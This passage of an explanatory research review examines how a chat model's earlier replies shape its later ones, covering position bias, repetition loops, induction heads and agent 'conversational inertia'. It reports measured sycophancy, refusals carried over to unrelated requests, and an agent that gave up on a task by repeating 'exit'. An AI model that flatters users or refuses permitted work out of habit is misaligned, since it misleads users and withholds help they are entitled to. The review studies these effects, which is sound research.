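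| Task | Own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | No replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember a detail mentioned in passing | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
| Use the latest values after many changes | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Hold back until the conditions for acting are met | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

The three scores for GPT-5.5's replies average 61.5, a gain of 7.5 points over the models' own replies. The paper gives this average as 68.0, which would make the gain 13.9 points.

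In one task of the first type, the user complains early on about cat hair on the couch. More than 40 turns later, after chat about skincare and television, the user asks for ten flowers for the home and suggests lilies, which are poisonous to cats. Ye and colleagues explain that a strong reply to the early remark turns it into an explicit condition, such as recommending only pet-safe plants. The model can then use that condition when it chooses the flowers. Without the replies, the context contains only the complaint about cat hair.

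But this benefit came mostly from GPT-5.5's replies. For nearly all the configurations, those replies came from a different model, and one with the highest overall score on the benchmark, so they may have supplied knowledge that a weaker model lacked. The models' own replies raised the average by only 3.1 points over no replies, and eight of the 17 configurations did better without them. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 48.5 to 69.6 when its replies were removed, and GPT-5.4 from 62.1 to 71.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 35.0 to 16.6. These three differences are large, but small ones mean little in a single run on 34 tasks.

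Removing the model's earlier replies had a much more consistent effect on the second type of task. The average score rose by 13.8 points, and none of the 17 configurations lost more than half a point. In one conversation, the user sets the monthly price of a software plan at 99, lowers it to 79, raises it to 129 and finally returns it to 99, while also changing the discounts and other prices. The user then asks for the complete price list. All the correct values are in the user's messages, but the model's own summaries along the way also contain outdated values, which the model can confuse with the updates.

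GPT-5.5's replies did no harm here, but they added almost nothing to the user's messages. In the third type of task, the user sets strict conditions for an action, such as quarantining a batch of medicine, and later asks for a plan before any are met. Models tended to write the plan whichever history they had, so the mistake doesn't seem to come from their earlier replies.

### When do earlier replies help?

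An earlier reply is most useful when it contains something the user's messages do not. If the user asks for a gentler opening to an essay or says that the second reference is wrong, the model needs to see the essay or the references. A reply can also help by stating what the user only hinted at, if the model inferred it correctly. It is likely to hurt when it contains a guess, or a value the user has since changed, especially if the user's messages already contain everything the task requires.

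An earlier reply can both help and harm the next one. In the Vico conversation, GPT-5.2 needed its earlier code in order to revise it, but that code contained the false addresses. A program that can only keep or drop whole replies would have to either keep the false addresses or lose the code. Li and colleagues found that removing a single reply could help or harm the result.

Huang and colleagues tried to automate a simpler decision, whether to send the earlier replies at all. For each new message, they trained a classifier to predict whether GPT-5 would prefer the answer written with the full history. Their program then subtracts a penalty for length:

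$$S_i = \hat{P}_i - \lambda\,\frac{l_i}{\bar{l}}$$

Here $\hat{P}_i$ is the predicted probability that the full history wins, $l_i$ is the number of tokens in the earlier replies at turn $i$, $\bar{l}$ is the average of $l_i$ over all turns, and $\lambda$ sets how much the tokens lower the score. The program sends the replies if $S_i$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1, $\tau$ is 0.4 and the predicted probability is 0.55. With replies of average length, the score is 0.45, so the program sends them. With replies twice that length, the score is 0.35, so the program leaves them out.

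With GPT-5.2, this kept over 99% of the performance of always sending the full history, while using 87% as many tokens. That 13% reduction is small, given that more than a third of the messages stand alone. The classifier was weak, with an F1 score of 0.61 (F1 measures accuracy, with a maximum of 1). None of its features, including whether the message was a new request, was statistically significant by itself.

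The program can save more tokens if it drops replies more freely. In a test on all four models, it saved 38–49% of the tokens. Depending on the model, the answers were at least as good as with the full history on 87.5–92.7% of turns and worse on the rest.

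## Do the most recent turns count for more than older ones?

When a conversation outgrows the context window, a program may drop the oldest messages first. That makes sense only if old turns affect the next reply less than recent ones do. The evidence for this is mixed. A model's architecture favours the start of the context in some ways and the end in others. In experiments, the last reply predicted a model's behaviour much better than the replies before it did, yet editing an early reply was about as likely to change the final answer as editing a late one.

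### Why early tokens gain influence

The causal mask lets each token in a language model attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In a single layer, the mask doesn't favour any of the tokens it allows, so if all the scores are equal, a token spreads its weight evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. A bias towards early tokens appears only when the model has several layers.

Consider a context of three tokens in which each token attends equally to everything it can reach. After one layer, the third token has drawn a third of its information from each of the three. In the second layer it again takes a third from each, but half of the second token's information now comes from the first token, and so does a third of its own. The first token's share is therefore

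$$\tfrac13 \cdot 1 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac{11}{18} \approx 61\%$$

A third layer raises this to 79%. The first token gains because it reaches the third token directly and also through the second.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of this result. Let $P_t(i \leftarrow j)$ be the share of token $i$'s information that comes from token $j$ after $t$ layers of attention. For every token after the first,

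$$P_t(i \leftarrow j) \le C\,\bigl(1 - (j-1)\,\epsilon\bigr)^t$$

where $C$ and $\epsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as layers are added, so in an infinitely deep network all the information would come from the first token.

The proof relies on the exponential formula that turns attention scores into weights. The formula gives every permitted token at least a little weight, so every route back to the first token keeps some weight. Wu and colleagues use this to explain attention sinks, which are positions, often the first token, that attract heavy attention whatever they contain. They cite experiments in which the sinks weakened when researchers replaced the formula with one that can set weights to exactly zero.

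An attention sink doesn't show that the model is using what the first token means. In a chat, that token is often just the marker for the start of the text.

### Penalties for distance

Models also need to know how far apart two tokens are, and the methods that supply this information tend to favour nearby tokens. The simplest is ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases". It subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the tokens:

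$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m\,(i-j)$$

Here $m$ is a fixed slope. Suppose it is 1/256, and two earlier tokens match the current one equally well, but one is 400 places further back, about the length of one long reply. The more distant token gets $e^{-400/256} \approx 0.21$ times the weight of the nearer one. At 800 places further back, it would get about 0.04 times the weight. A better match can make up for the distance: at 400 places, the older token gets equal weight if its content score is higher by 400/256, or about 1.56.

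Most current chat models with public designs use rotary position encoding instead of such a fixed penalty. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a query with a key, the result depends on the difference between their angles, which reflects the distance between the tokens. Different parts of the query and key rotate at different speeds, and earlier research found that models rely mostly on the slow parts. For the slowest part, Wu and colleagues derived a decay of roughly $e^{-c(i-j)^2\theta^2}$, where $\theta$ is about 1/10,000 per token and $c$ is a constant. If $c$ is 1, a token 400 places back keeps 99.8% of its weight.

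Even ALiBi's much steeper penalty may not be enough to favour recent tokens, because the effect of the causal mask builds up over the layers. In the theory of Wu and colleagues, the influence of a token $x$ places back after $t$ layers is proportional to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-xm}$$

The first factor is the number of routes by which information can travel that distance, including routes through intermediate tokens, and the second is the penalty. Their product peaks at about $x^* = t/(e^m - 1)$, where $t$ is the number of layers and $m$ is the slope. With 32 layers, the peak is about 8,200 tokens back for a slope of 1/256 and 49 tokens back for a slope of 1/2.

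### The missing part of the theory

The first token has much less influence in real models than this theory predicts. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to residual connections, which the theory leaves out. Residual connections add each layer's result to the information a token already holds, so the token keeps much of its own content. Because the model predicts the next word from the last token in the context, this gives the end of the context more influence.

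Adding residual connections to the three-token example changes the result completely. The table shows how much of the third token's information comes from each position:

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of attention | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers of attention | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, each keeping 80% of what a token already held | 13% | 12% | 75% |

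In the last row, the middle token has slightly less influence than the others. Herasimchyk and colleagues found a similar U shape in many real models. They tested ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and used each layer's output to estimate how much the layer kept from its input and how much came from attention. They then measured each input token's influence directly by calculating how much altering it slightly would change the probability of the model's predicted next word.

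Their theory matched these measurements well, with an average gap of 0.09 between the predicted and measured profiles (0 is a perfect match). The gap was 0.62 when they left out the residual connections. Half of the models used ALiBi and half used rotary encoding (one of them only in some layers), so the U shape doesn't depend on a fixed distance penalty.

However, the main measurements used 256-token passages of ordinary web text, which are shorter than a single 400-token reply and have no user or assistant turns. The results explain why a model might be more sensitive to both ends of its input, but they can't show that the last turn of a chat counts for more than the one before it.

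### "Lost in the Middle"

The U shape resembles a well-known result about long inputs. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that models retrieved information less accurately from the middle of a long input than from the beginning or the end. The models in that study are now several generations old.

Their training data may have contributed. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item among eight and copy its label. When the matching item was always first or last in training, the networks later did worst when it was in the middle. This pattern did not appear when the match was equally likely to be in any position during training.

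Newer models may still have the underlying bias. Herasimchyk and colleagues found a U-shaped profile in an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a model family from 2025, but they say they have not linked such profiles to retrieval failures. A model could be more sensitive to the ends of its input in general and still find a fact in the middle when it needs that fact to answer a question.

Current models still miss old information. For example, they score low on remembering passing remarks in the benchmark by Ye and colleagues. But those scores don't separate the effect of a remark's position from the effect of how indirect it was, so they don't show whether models are worse at using information from the middle of the context.

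### Does one refusal lead to another?

A more direct approach is to record what a model does on each turn and test how well that predicts what it does next. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, did this for wrong answers to factual questions, refusals and sycophancy. They ran 100 conversations of 20 alternating user and model turns for each model and set of questions. The main results cover the open models Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and LLaMA-3.1-8B.

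They treated each conversation as a Markov chain with two states. A Markov chain is a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Here the states are "the behaviour appeared" ($+$) and "it did not" ($-$). Adding the probabilities of staying in each state gives a number called the trace:

$$\text{trace} = P(+\mid +) + P(-\mid -)$$

If the previous reply made no difference, $P(+\mid +)$ would equal $P(+\mid -)$ and the trace would be exactly 1. Anything above 1 means that the model tends to do again what it has just done. The table gives averages for the three open models, with small differences due to rounding:

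| Behaviour and questions | Rate after a reply with it | Rate after a reply without it | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, Natural Questions | 74% | 62% | 1.13 |
| Wrong answer, TriviaQA | 44% | 32% | 1.12 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 90% | 33% | 1.57 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 89% | 30% | 1.59 |
| Sycophancy, unsure user with the right answer | 55% | 23% | 1.33 |
| Sycophancy, confident user with a wrong answer | 25% | 11% | 1.14 |

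On Natural Questions, the models answered wrongly 74% of the time after a wrong answer and 62% of the time after a correct one. They were wrong mostly because the questions were hard, so Simhi and colleagues overstate the effect of earlier errors when they cite the 74% figure to call wrong answers strongly self-reinforcing.

The team also tested two closed models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on everything except refusals. Their traces ranged from 0.99 to 1.40 and were again highest for the unsure user with the right answer.

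Subtracting 1 from the trace gives the chain's second eigenvalue, which is also the difference between the two rates in the table. For refusals on SORRY-Bench it is 0.90 + 0.67 − 1 = 0.57, so a refusal raises the chance of refusing the next request by 57 percentage points compared with a non-refusal. Summing over the two possible replies in between, we get the probability of a refusal two turns later. It is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.33 = 0.84 starting from a refusal and 0.33 × 0.90 + 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.52 starting from a non-refusal. The difference is 0.32, which is 0.57 squared. After three turns it is 0.57 cubed, or 0.19.

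These later figures assume that each reply affects only the next one, and that the effect is passed along from there. To find out whether older replies add anything of their own, Simhi and colleagues compared runs of the same behaviour that differed only at the far end:

$$\Delta_k = P(+\mid \underbrace{+,\dots,+}_{k}) - P(+\mid \underbrace{+,\dots,+}_{k-1},\,-)$$

$\Delta_1$ measures the effect of the last reply, $\Delta_2$ measures how much the reply before it adds once the last one is known, and $\Delta_3$ measures the same thing one reply further back. The values fell sharply from $\Delta_1$ to $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ but stayed above zero. By this measure, the most recent reply counts for much more than older ones.

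### The problem of similar questions

The order of the questions could produce much of this pattern without any influence from earlier replies. To make the conversations coherent, Simhi and colleagues followed each question with the most similar unused one. Even a model that received each question without any history could show the pattern if it always refused requests about weapons. When the weapons questions came one after another, nearly every refusal would follow another refusal, and the trace could approach 2.

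The similar ordering could also exaggerate the advantage of the last turn, because each question was chosen to match the one immediately before it and would often be less similar to earlier ones.

When the team shuffled the questions, the link between one reply and the next became much weaker. They conclude that carryover requires a coherent topic. But shuffling would have the same effect on the imaginary model with no history, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

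Comparing a model's answers to the same question in different conversations is a better test. Of the SORRY-Bench questions that came up more than once, LLaMA-3.1-8B refused only 9.7% in some conversations but not in others. It was consistent on the other 90%, so the questions themselves probably explain much of the 57-point gap. This evidence isn't conclusive, since some questions may have come up only twice, after similar replies. The gap is also an average over three models, and the team shows LLaMA's own trace only as a point on a graph. For the unsure user with the right answer, 33.3% of repeated questions got mixed responses, which leaves more room for the conversation history to have had an effect.

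Simhi and colleagues also drew conversations from only 200 questions, so that more questions would recur. They kept the questions that had followed both a reply with the behaviour and a reply without it. On the same question, LLaMA tended to repeat what it had just done. As in the main results, the tendency was weak for wrong answers and stronger for refusals and sycophancy. Similar questions therefore can't explain all of the carryover. The test still doesn't isolate the effect of the last reply, because whatever earlier text changed that reply was still in the context and could have affected the next one directly.

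For each behaviour, the team also averaged the model's internal state at the start of replies with the behaviour and at the start of replies without it, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angles were 34 to 67 degrees for refusals and 6 to 14 degrees for wrong answers. Across models and question sets, larger angles went with higher traces (rank correlation 0.78), and the team describes the model as "geometrically trapped" by its past behaviour. However, shuffling the questions greatly weakened the link between angle and trace while leaving the angles about the same. The angle seems to measure how clearly a model distinguishes refusing from answering. A clear distinction would make the model respond consistently to similar questions whether or not its earlier replies influenced it.

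### Editing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of distance in Turn Surgery, an experiment in which they blanked out one earlier reply at a time. In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one of these edits improved the final score. In 100 of those 151, editing any one of several replies helped.

The effect of editing a reply barely depended on how far back the reply was. The correlation between the effect and the number of user turns after the reply was −0.005, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation with the reply's relative position in its conversation was −0.139, so editing replies near the start helped slightly more.

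Li and colleagues selected only conversations in which sharding had clearly lowered the score, so the 63.7% does not apply to conversations in general. Earlier replies are most likely to have caused trouble in the selected conversations, which also have the most room for improvement.

Some successes could also be due to chance, especially since the team tested about six edits per conversation. If simply running the model again had a 10% chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one, six independent attempts would succeed at least once in 47% of conversations. The team observed 48.4% for tasks marked right or wrong. The true chance may be much lower than 10%, but the models did vary, since only 71.7% of the edits that the team reran gave consistent results.

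This randomness would also hide part of any real correlation with distance. The design may give early edits an advantage. After an edit to the first reply, the model rewrites the rest of the conversation and has several chances to avoid its original mistake, but it rewrites only the final answer after an edit to the reply just before it. This advantage could cancel out any stronger direct effect of recent replies.

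Li and colleagues also tested whether attention could identify the replies that mattered. In Qwen3-14B, the amount of attention a reply received did not predict whether editing it would help or change nothing. Attention weights, which position encoding adjusts, are therefore a poor guide to which replies affect the outcome.

### How an old reply can still matter

The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different kinds of influence. Simhi and colleagues measure how much an older reply adds once the newer ones are known. Li and colleagues change the older reply and let the newer ones change with it, so their result also includes the older reply's effects through the newer ones.

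By the end of the problem about John's tree, from the study by Huang and colleagues, the latest reply already contained the faulty figures from the first, so the model would have gained little from reading the first one as well. But if the first reply had been "Acknowledged", the model might never have calculated a volume.

This explanation works only if the effect doesn't fade much as it passes from reply to reply. If it shrank to 0.57 of its size at each step, as in the refusal example, edits several turns back would usually have much less effect than recent ones, and the correlation between distance and effect should reflect that. A number stays the same when it is copied exactly from one reply to the next, whereas a tendency to refuse can weaken whenever the user asks for something different.

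The conversations also differed in how much the model needed from earlier turns. In the tests by Simhi and colleagues, each question was self-contained, so the model needed nothing from them. In a sharded conversation, the final answer depends on information from every turn, so an early misunderstanding can still affect it. Ordinary chats contain both self-contained messages and messages that depend on earlier turns, which may be why the last exchange alone was often enough in the real chats that Huang and colleagues studied.

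How an old reply influences the next one matters when a program shortens a live conversation. Turn Surgery rewrites every reply after the edit, but an application that drops its oldest messages leaves the later replies unchanged. If one of those replies has already copied a mistake, deleting the original will not remove the mistake from the context.

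## Why does a pattern become more likely each time the model repeats it?

Language models learn in training that text tends to repeat itself. A name in the first paragraph of an article will probably come up again, and a list that starts with dashes will probably continue with them. This helps a model continue a document sensibly. In a chat, however, the model wrote much of the document itself, so a phrase, layout or decision from one reply is more likely to recur in the next.

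### Repeating one sentence

The clearest example is a model that gets stuck repeating itself. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) had a model continue an article about a lunar crater. It wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands", then repeated that sentence over and over. The team used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. People almost never repeat a sentence back to back. In the Wikipedia text the team used for training, the rate was about 0.02%.

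To measure what drives the loop, Xu and colleagues repeated a sentence 100 times in the model's input and recorded the probability of each token at every repetition. They tested a 750-million-parameter model on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. More than 90% of the tokens were more likely the second time the sentence appeared than the first. The probabilities then rose almost steadily with each repetition until they levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect.

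The effect was stronger for sentences with a higher initial probability. The probability of sentences from books and Wikipedia rose faster than that of the random strings and came close to its maximum after a few repetitions. Greedy decoding produces likely sentences, so the text it generates is especially prone to repetition.

*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect in larger models. Repeating the sentence "Answer is A" to LLaMA-7B raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repetitions greatly raised the probability of a sentence in every model tested, from 125 million to 65 billion parameters. Even the probability of random strings rose from nearly zero to nearly one, a bigger rise than Xu and colleagues had seen. Yan and colleagues suggest that larger models and more training text explain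 the difference.

They also looked for the smallest unit that reinforces itself by keeping two tokens of a random sentence fixed and replacing all the others with new random tokens at each repetition. When the two fixed tokens were next to each other, the probability of the second rose from 0 to about 0.4 within several repetitions. With other tokens in between, it rose to about 0.2, and the size of the gap made little difference. A pattern can therefore grow stronger even if most of the words around it change. By the same logic, an assistant that opens a reply with "Great question" would strengthen the link between the start of its turn and the word "Great", whatever the rest of the reply was about. But these tests used OPT and LLaMA, which only continue text, and the further training that turns such a model into an assistant may weaken the effect.

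Yan and colleagues trace the effect to the training data. In English Wikipedia, they found that the more often a token had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. Raising the probability of a repeated token therefore helps a model predict ordinary text.

Researchers still disagree about whether the training text or the trained network causes repetitive loops. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes evidence for both. In one set of experiments, GPT-2 models trained on more repetitive text also wrote more repetitive text. Other researchers attribute the loops to copying circuits inside the network. These explanations are compatible, since the training text could cause the circuits to form.

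### Induction heads

The best-known copying circuit relies on an induction head, which is a type of attention head. Attention heads are the attention operations that a model runs in parallel in each layer. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next.

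Take the sequence A B C A B, an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), where each letter is a token. The model predicts C in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token into the position after it. The third position, which holds C, now also records that B came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head processes the second B. The query from this B matches the key of any position that records a B just before it, so most of the attention goes to the third position.
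3. The head copies the token it finds there, which raises the probability of C.

The circuit needs the first step because a token can only attend to earlier tokens. The first B came before C, so its position holds no information about C. But C can attend to the B before it, which then allows the second B to attend to C. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason the circuit needs two attention layers.

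Once the model has written C, the same steps favour A, then B, then C again. Each repetition adds another match. Suppose an induction head gives a matching position 100 times as much weight as any other position in a context of 400 tokens. One match would get 20% of the head's attention. Two matches would together get 33%, four would get 50% and eight would get 67%. If all the matches point to the same next token, the signal to copy it keeps growing, but by less and less, because the total can't exceed 100%. These invented numbers show how copying could produce both the rise and the ceiling that Xu and colleagues observed.

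The evidence for induction heads is strongest in small models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes the original experiments on models with one to three layers. Researchers measured how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how much it gains from context. This gain grew during training as induction heads appeared, and shrank when researchers removed those heads. In larger models the mechanism is more complex, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

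Induction heads explain how a model can extend a pattern already in its context, but some loops start without anything to copy. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a second mechanism, in which attention collapses onto tokens with little information, such as line breaks.

### The model's own replies as examples

A model can learn a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if the input is "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", the model will probably continue with "maison". A chat has much the same form as a list of examples, since each user message is followed by a reply. Someone has usually checked the examples in a prompt, but the replies in a chat may be the model's own guesses, and the format doesn't distinguish between the two.

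A model can carry over more from these examples than their exact words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that some induction heads copy single tokens while others copy whole words or expressions by their meaning. When they disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. An assistant could therefore keep making the same point in new words.

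A model can learn the format of an answer from repeated examples even when their content is hidden. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B examples of multiple-choice questions, then hid the questions and the option text but kept the labels "A." to "D." and the word "Answer:". The model was just as likely to reply with one of the four letters. When they replaced the labels and the word "Answer:" with equivalents, that probability fell sharply.

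The same tendency can lead a model to a wrong answer. In another of their examples, LLaMA-65B had to decide whether a sentence was positive. After examples that repeated the answer "True", it answered "True" for a sentence about revenue falling by 5% in Finland.

Tone is harder to measure, but developers can control it. *Retcon* (2026) describes inserting an instruction before every turn, such as how cheerful the turn should be, so that the current conversation becomes a set of labelled examples. This method controlled the tone of the next turn more accurately than giving the model complete example conversations. A tone can also grow without such labels. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), models that talked to copies of themselves drifted into increasing validation or repeated slogans.

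A decision can carry over even when the two replies share few words. Simhi and colleagues found that models that had just refused a request were more likely to refuse the next one, although the similarity between the questions explained part of the link. An attention head that copies tokens might repeat "I can't help with that", but copying doesn't explain why the model would treat a different request as one to refuse. In-context learning is the more natural explanation for decisions, though researchers know less about how it works inside the model.

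### What weakens the loop

A toy example makes it easier to compare the remedies. Suppose a phrase has a 10% chance of appearing in an assistant's first reply, and each use adds 1 to its log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. After $n$ uses, its probability in the next reply is

$$p_n = \frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-n}}$$

This is an illustration, not a measurement. The table also shows what would happen if a penalty took 1.5 off the log-odds of any phrase already used, and if a new subject took off 3 because the phrase no longer fitted:

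| Earlier uses | No remedy | With penalty | After a change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 23% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 45% | 15% | 4% |
| 3 | 69% | 33% | 10% |
| 4 | 86% | 58% | 23% |

The fastest growth comes in the middle. It slows near the top because a probability can't go above 100%.

Random sampling gives the model chances to avoid the phrase. In the toy example, there is a 59% chance that the phrase doesn't appear in any of the first five replies. After one use, there is still a 27% chance that it stays out of the next five. After four uses, that chance is almost zero, so sampling helps mainly early on. Sampling can also start a loop that greedy decoding would avoid. If the model could only use the phrase or leave it out, greedy decoding would never use it at 10%, but would use it every time once the probability passed 50%.

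Sampling usually reduces this repetition. Xu and colleagues give two reasons. Sampled sentences start out less likely, so they reinforce themselves less, and random choices can break a repetition that has started. In *Penalty Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023) measured the effect on GPT2-XL by counting the generated tokens that had appeared before and were now more likely than at their previous appearance. These tokens made up 44.1% of the text with greedy decoding, 23.7% with sampling from the five most likely tokens, and 17.6% with sampling from the smallest set of tokens with a combined probability of 95%.

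With a repetition penalty, the share was only 5.4%. Before picking a token, the program divides the positive scores of recently used tokens by a number such as 1.5. A score of 9 becomes 6, which cuts the token's odds relative to an unused token by a factor of about 20. A score of 3 becomes 2, which cuts them by a factor of only 2.7, so the penalty weakens the strongest patterns most. This measure somewhat overstates the penalty's effect, because a text with fewer repeated tokens also has fewer that could count as reinforced.

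A penalty also lowers the probability of words that should recur, such as "the" or the name of the person under discussion. If it is too strong, the text can drift off its subject or end too soon, because the end-of-text marker becomes more likely relative to words already used. Zhu and colleagues therefore penalised only words from the last 100 tokens and made early endings less likely. Because the penalty applies to tokens, it would do little to stop the model from repeating an idea in different words or repeating a decision.

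Training can reduce this tendency. Xu and colleagues filled the model's input with copies of one sentence and trained the model to give each token a fixed fraction of its probability in the previous copy. With a fraction of one half, a token at 80% in one copy would have a target of 40% in the next and 20% in the one after. This reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

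The evidence on changes of subject is much weaker, since the shuffling test by Simhi and colleagues was inconclusive. Yan and colleagues give a reason to expect an effect. They describe the links between tokens as competing, so a new subject should activate other links that make other words more likely. The old replies stay in the context, though. In the toy example, the phrase's probability would fall from 86% to 23% when the subject changed and rise back to 86% if the user returned to the old subject.

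### An inserted word in speech models

The experiments by Xu and Yan used repeated text that a model might never have produced in a conversation. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) tested self-reinforcement during a conversation. Full-duplex models listen and speak at the same time, and produce tokens continuously even while the other person is talking. Over long conversations, they can get stuck on phrases. After about six minutes, one kept repeating "you go back to your normal life".

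The team took 20 moments from recorded conversations for each of two models, PersonaPlex and Moshi. They forced the model to output the word "purple" between 0 and 32 times, then let it speak freely for 20 seconds. Nobody had mentioned purple in the previous two minutes, and neither model said it without an insertion. The more times the team inserted the word, the more often PersonaPlex repeated it, with a steep rise up to four insertions and a slower one after that. After 32 insertions, "purple" made up 28.4% of the words PersonaPlex said. In Moshi, it stayed below 10% at every number of insertions.

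Kim and colleagues chose both the word and the number of insertions, so the subject of the conversation can't explain the result. This makes the experiment much cleaner evidence than a correlation between one reply and the next. However, all 20 moments came from conversations in which the model later started repeating itself, so the models may have been unusually susceptible to repetition. Thirty-two forced repetitions are also far more than a model would normally produce by accident.

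In replays of up to an hour, Moshi became repetitive in 26 of 40 runs. With a repetition penalty on its last 512 text tokens, it became repetitive in none. But self-reinforcement may not have been the only cause. Moshi keeps only about the last four minutes of the conversation, and when Kim and colleagues made it also keep the first entry in its cache, without the penalty, only four runs became repetitive. This change also prevented the gibberish that had appeared in all 40 runs, while the repetition penalty alone did nothing to prevent it. The models' gibberish and long silences therefore seem to have a separate cause.

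### Conversational inertia

Repeated decisions are especially harmful for agents, which are models that act in an environment over many turns. In each round, the agent receives an observation, such as its position in a maze, and replies with a thought and an action. If it treats its earlier replies as examples to imitate, it may keep repeating an action that has already failed.

Wan, Cao and colleagues call this tendency conversational inertia in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026). They noticed that the tokens of a new reply attended disproportionately to the matching positions in earlier replies. The tenth token, for example, attended strongly to the tokens around the tenth position of each previous reply. They call this diagonal attention because it forms diagonal lines on a chart with the new reply on one axis and the earlier replies on the other.

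As the conversation grew, the share of attention going to earlier replies rose steadily, while the share going to user messages, which here carried the observations, stayed about the same. Attention to the system prompt fell. Some rise is expected when there are more replies to attend to, but the number of observations also grew without a similar gain in attention.

The team then compared ways of shortening the history in eight environments, including mazes, household tasks, an online shop, Hangman and the number puzzle 2048. The scores are averages out of 100:

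| History the model received | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4 | 48.3 | 64.6 |
| Sliding window of the last six rounds | 64.9 | 58.6 | 66.0 |
| Periodic clearing, with summaries | 68.8 | 57.9 | 67.5 |
| Periodic clearing | 68.9 | 59.2 | 71.1 |
| Periodic clearing after preference training | 72.5 | 59.8 | not tested |

With periodic clearing, the history grows to twelve rounds and the program then deletes all but the last one. The model receives about as much history on average as with a six-round window. However, clearing regularly removes nearly all the recent actions the model could imitate, while the window always keeps several. Clearing also lets the history grow beyond six rounds between deletions, which could help the agent remember more. Both differences seem to matter, since Qwen3-8B scored only 62.2 when it never received more than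 the last round, and only 62.1 when the program kept six rounds at each clearing instead of one.

Compared with clearing alone, adding summaries of the deleted rounds made almost no difference for Qwen3-8B and lowered the scores of the other two models. These results fit Wan and colleagues' conclusion that much of the benefit of summarising a history comes from removing the old replies. But the gain from clearing depends heavily on the model. Clearing beat the sliding window by 4.0 points for Qwen3-8B, 5.1 for GPT-4o-mini and only 0.6 for Llama.

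The preference training, called Context Preference Learning, needs no information about which actions succeed. At selected points in a task, the model produced one action from the full history and another from the last six rounds. The researchers then trained it to prefer the action from the shorter history. This raised Qwen3-8B's score from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history, and from 68.9 to 72.5 with clearing. All 8,000 training pairs came from the same eight environments as the tests, so part of the gain could come from familiarity with them. Training only 0.02% of the parameters still gave a score of 71.0, which makes memorising less likely but doesn't show that the training would work in a new environment.

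### Does the attention cause the repetition?

The attention patterns are correlational evidence. Preference training reduced diagonal attention by over 10%, more than it reduced attention to earlier replies in general, and scores rose at the same time. But the training could have improved the model's decisions in some other way and changed its attention as a side effect. Wan and colleagues say they have not established the cause. Li and colleagues had also found that the attention a reply received didn't predict whether editing it would help. A stronger test would suppress only the diagonal attention and count how often the model repeated an action.

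The agents' actions are also inconclusive. Qwen3-8B had more diagonal attention than Llama and repeated its last action more often (22% of steps versus 17% in the maze, and 28% versus 6% in a crafting game). But these are only two models, and repeating an action isn't always a mistake. An agent walking down a straight corridor has to choose the same direction several times.

A maze experiment gives better evidence that earlier actions influence later ones, whatever role attention plays. Wan and colleagues started an agent from the same position with one of two planted histories. The good history showed a direct route there (left, left, up, up), and the bad one showed back-and-forth movement (right, left, right, left). They ran 64 episodes of up to 60 steps. The bad history lowered scores under every method of managing the context, but the agent recovered better with some methods than with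 others. After the bad history, it scored 3.1 with the sliding window and 32.8 with periodic clearing.

The planted moves left the six-round window after a few turns, but their effect lasted. By then the agent had probably made similar moves of its own, which stayed in the window and prompted more. Errors can carry over from one reply to the next in the same way. The comparison doesn't test only imitation, though, because the good route also took the agent through more of the maze, so it may have learned more about the walls.

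Clearing can also delete information the agent needs. GPT-4o-mini did better with its full history than with periodic clearing in two of the eight environments, the household tasks and the online shop. But long histories can cause problems in household tasks, even with periodic clearing. In one task, Qwen3-8B got an unexpected result, apparently treated the task as impossible, and repeated the command "exit" until the program cleared its history.

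## Does one mistake make the next more likely?

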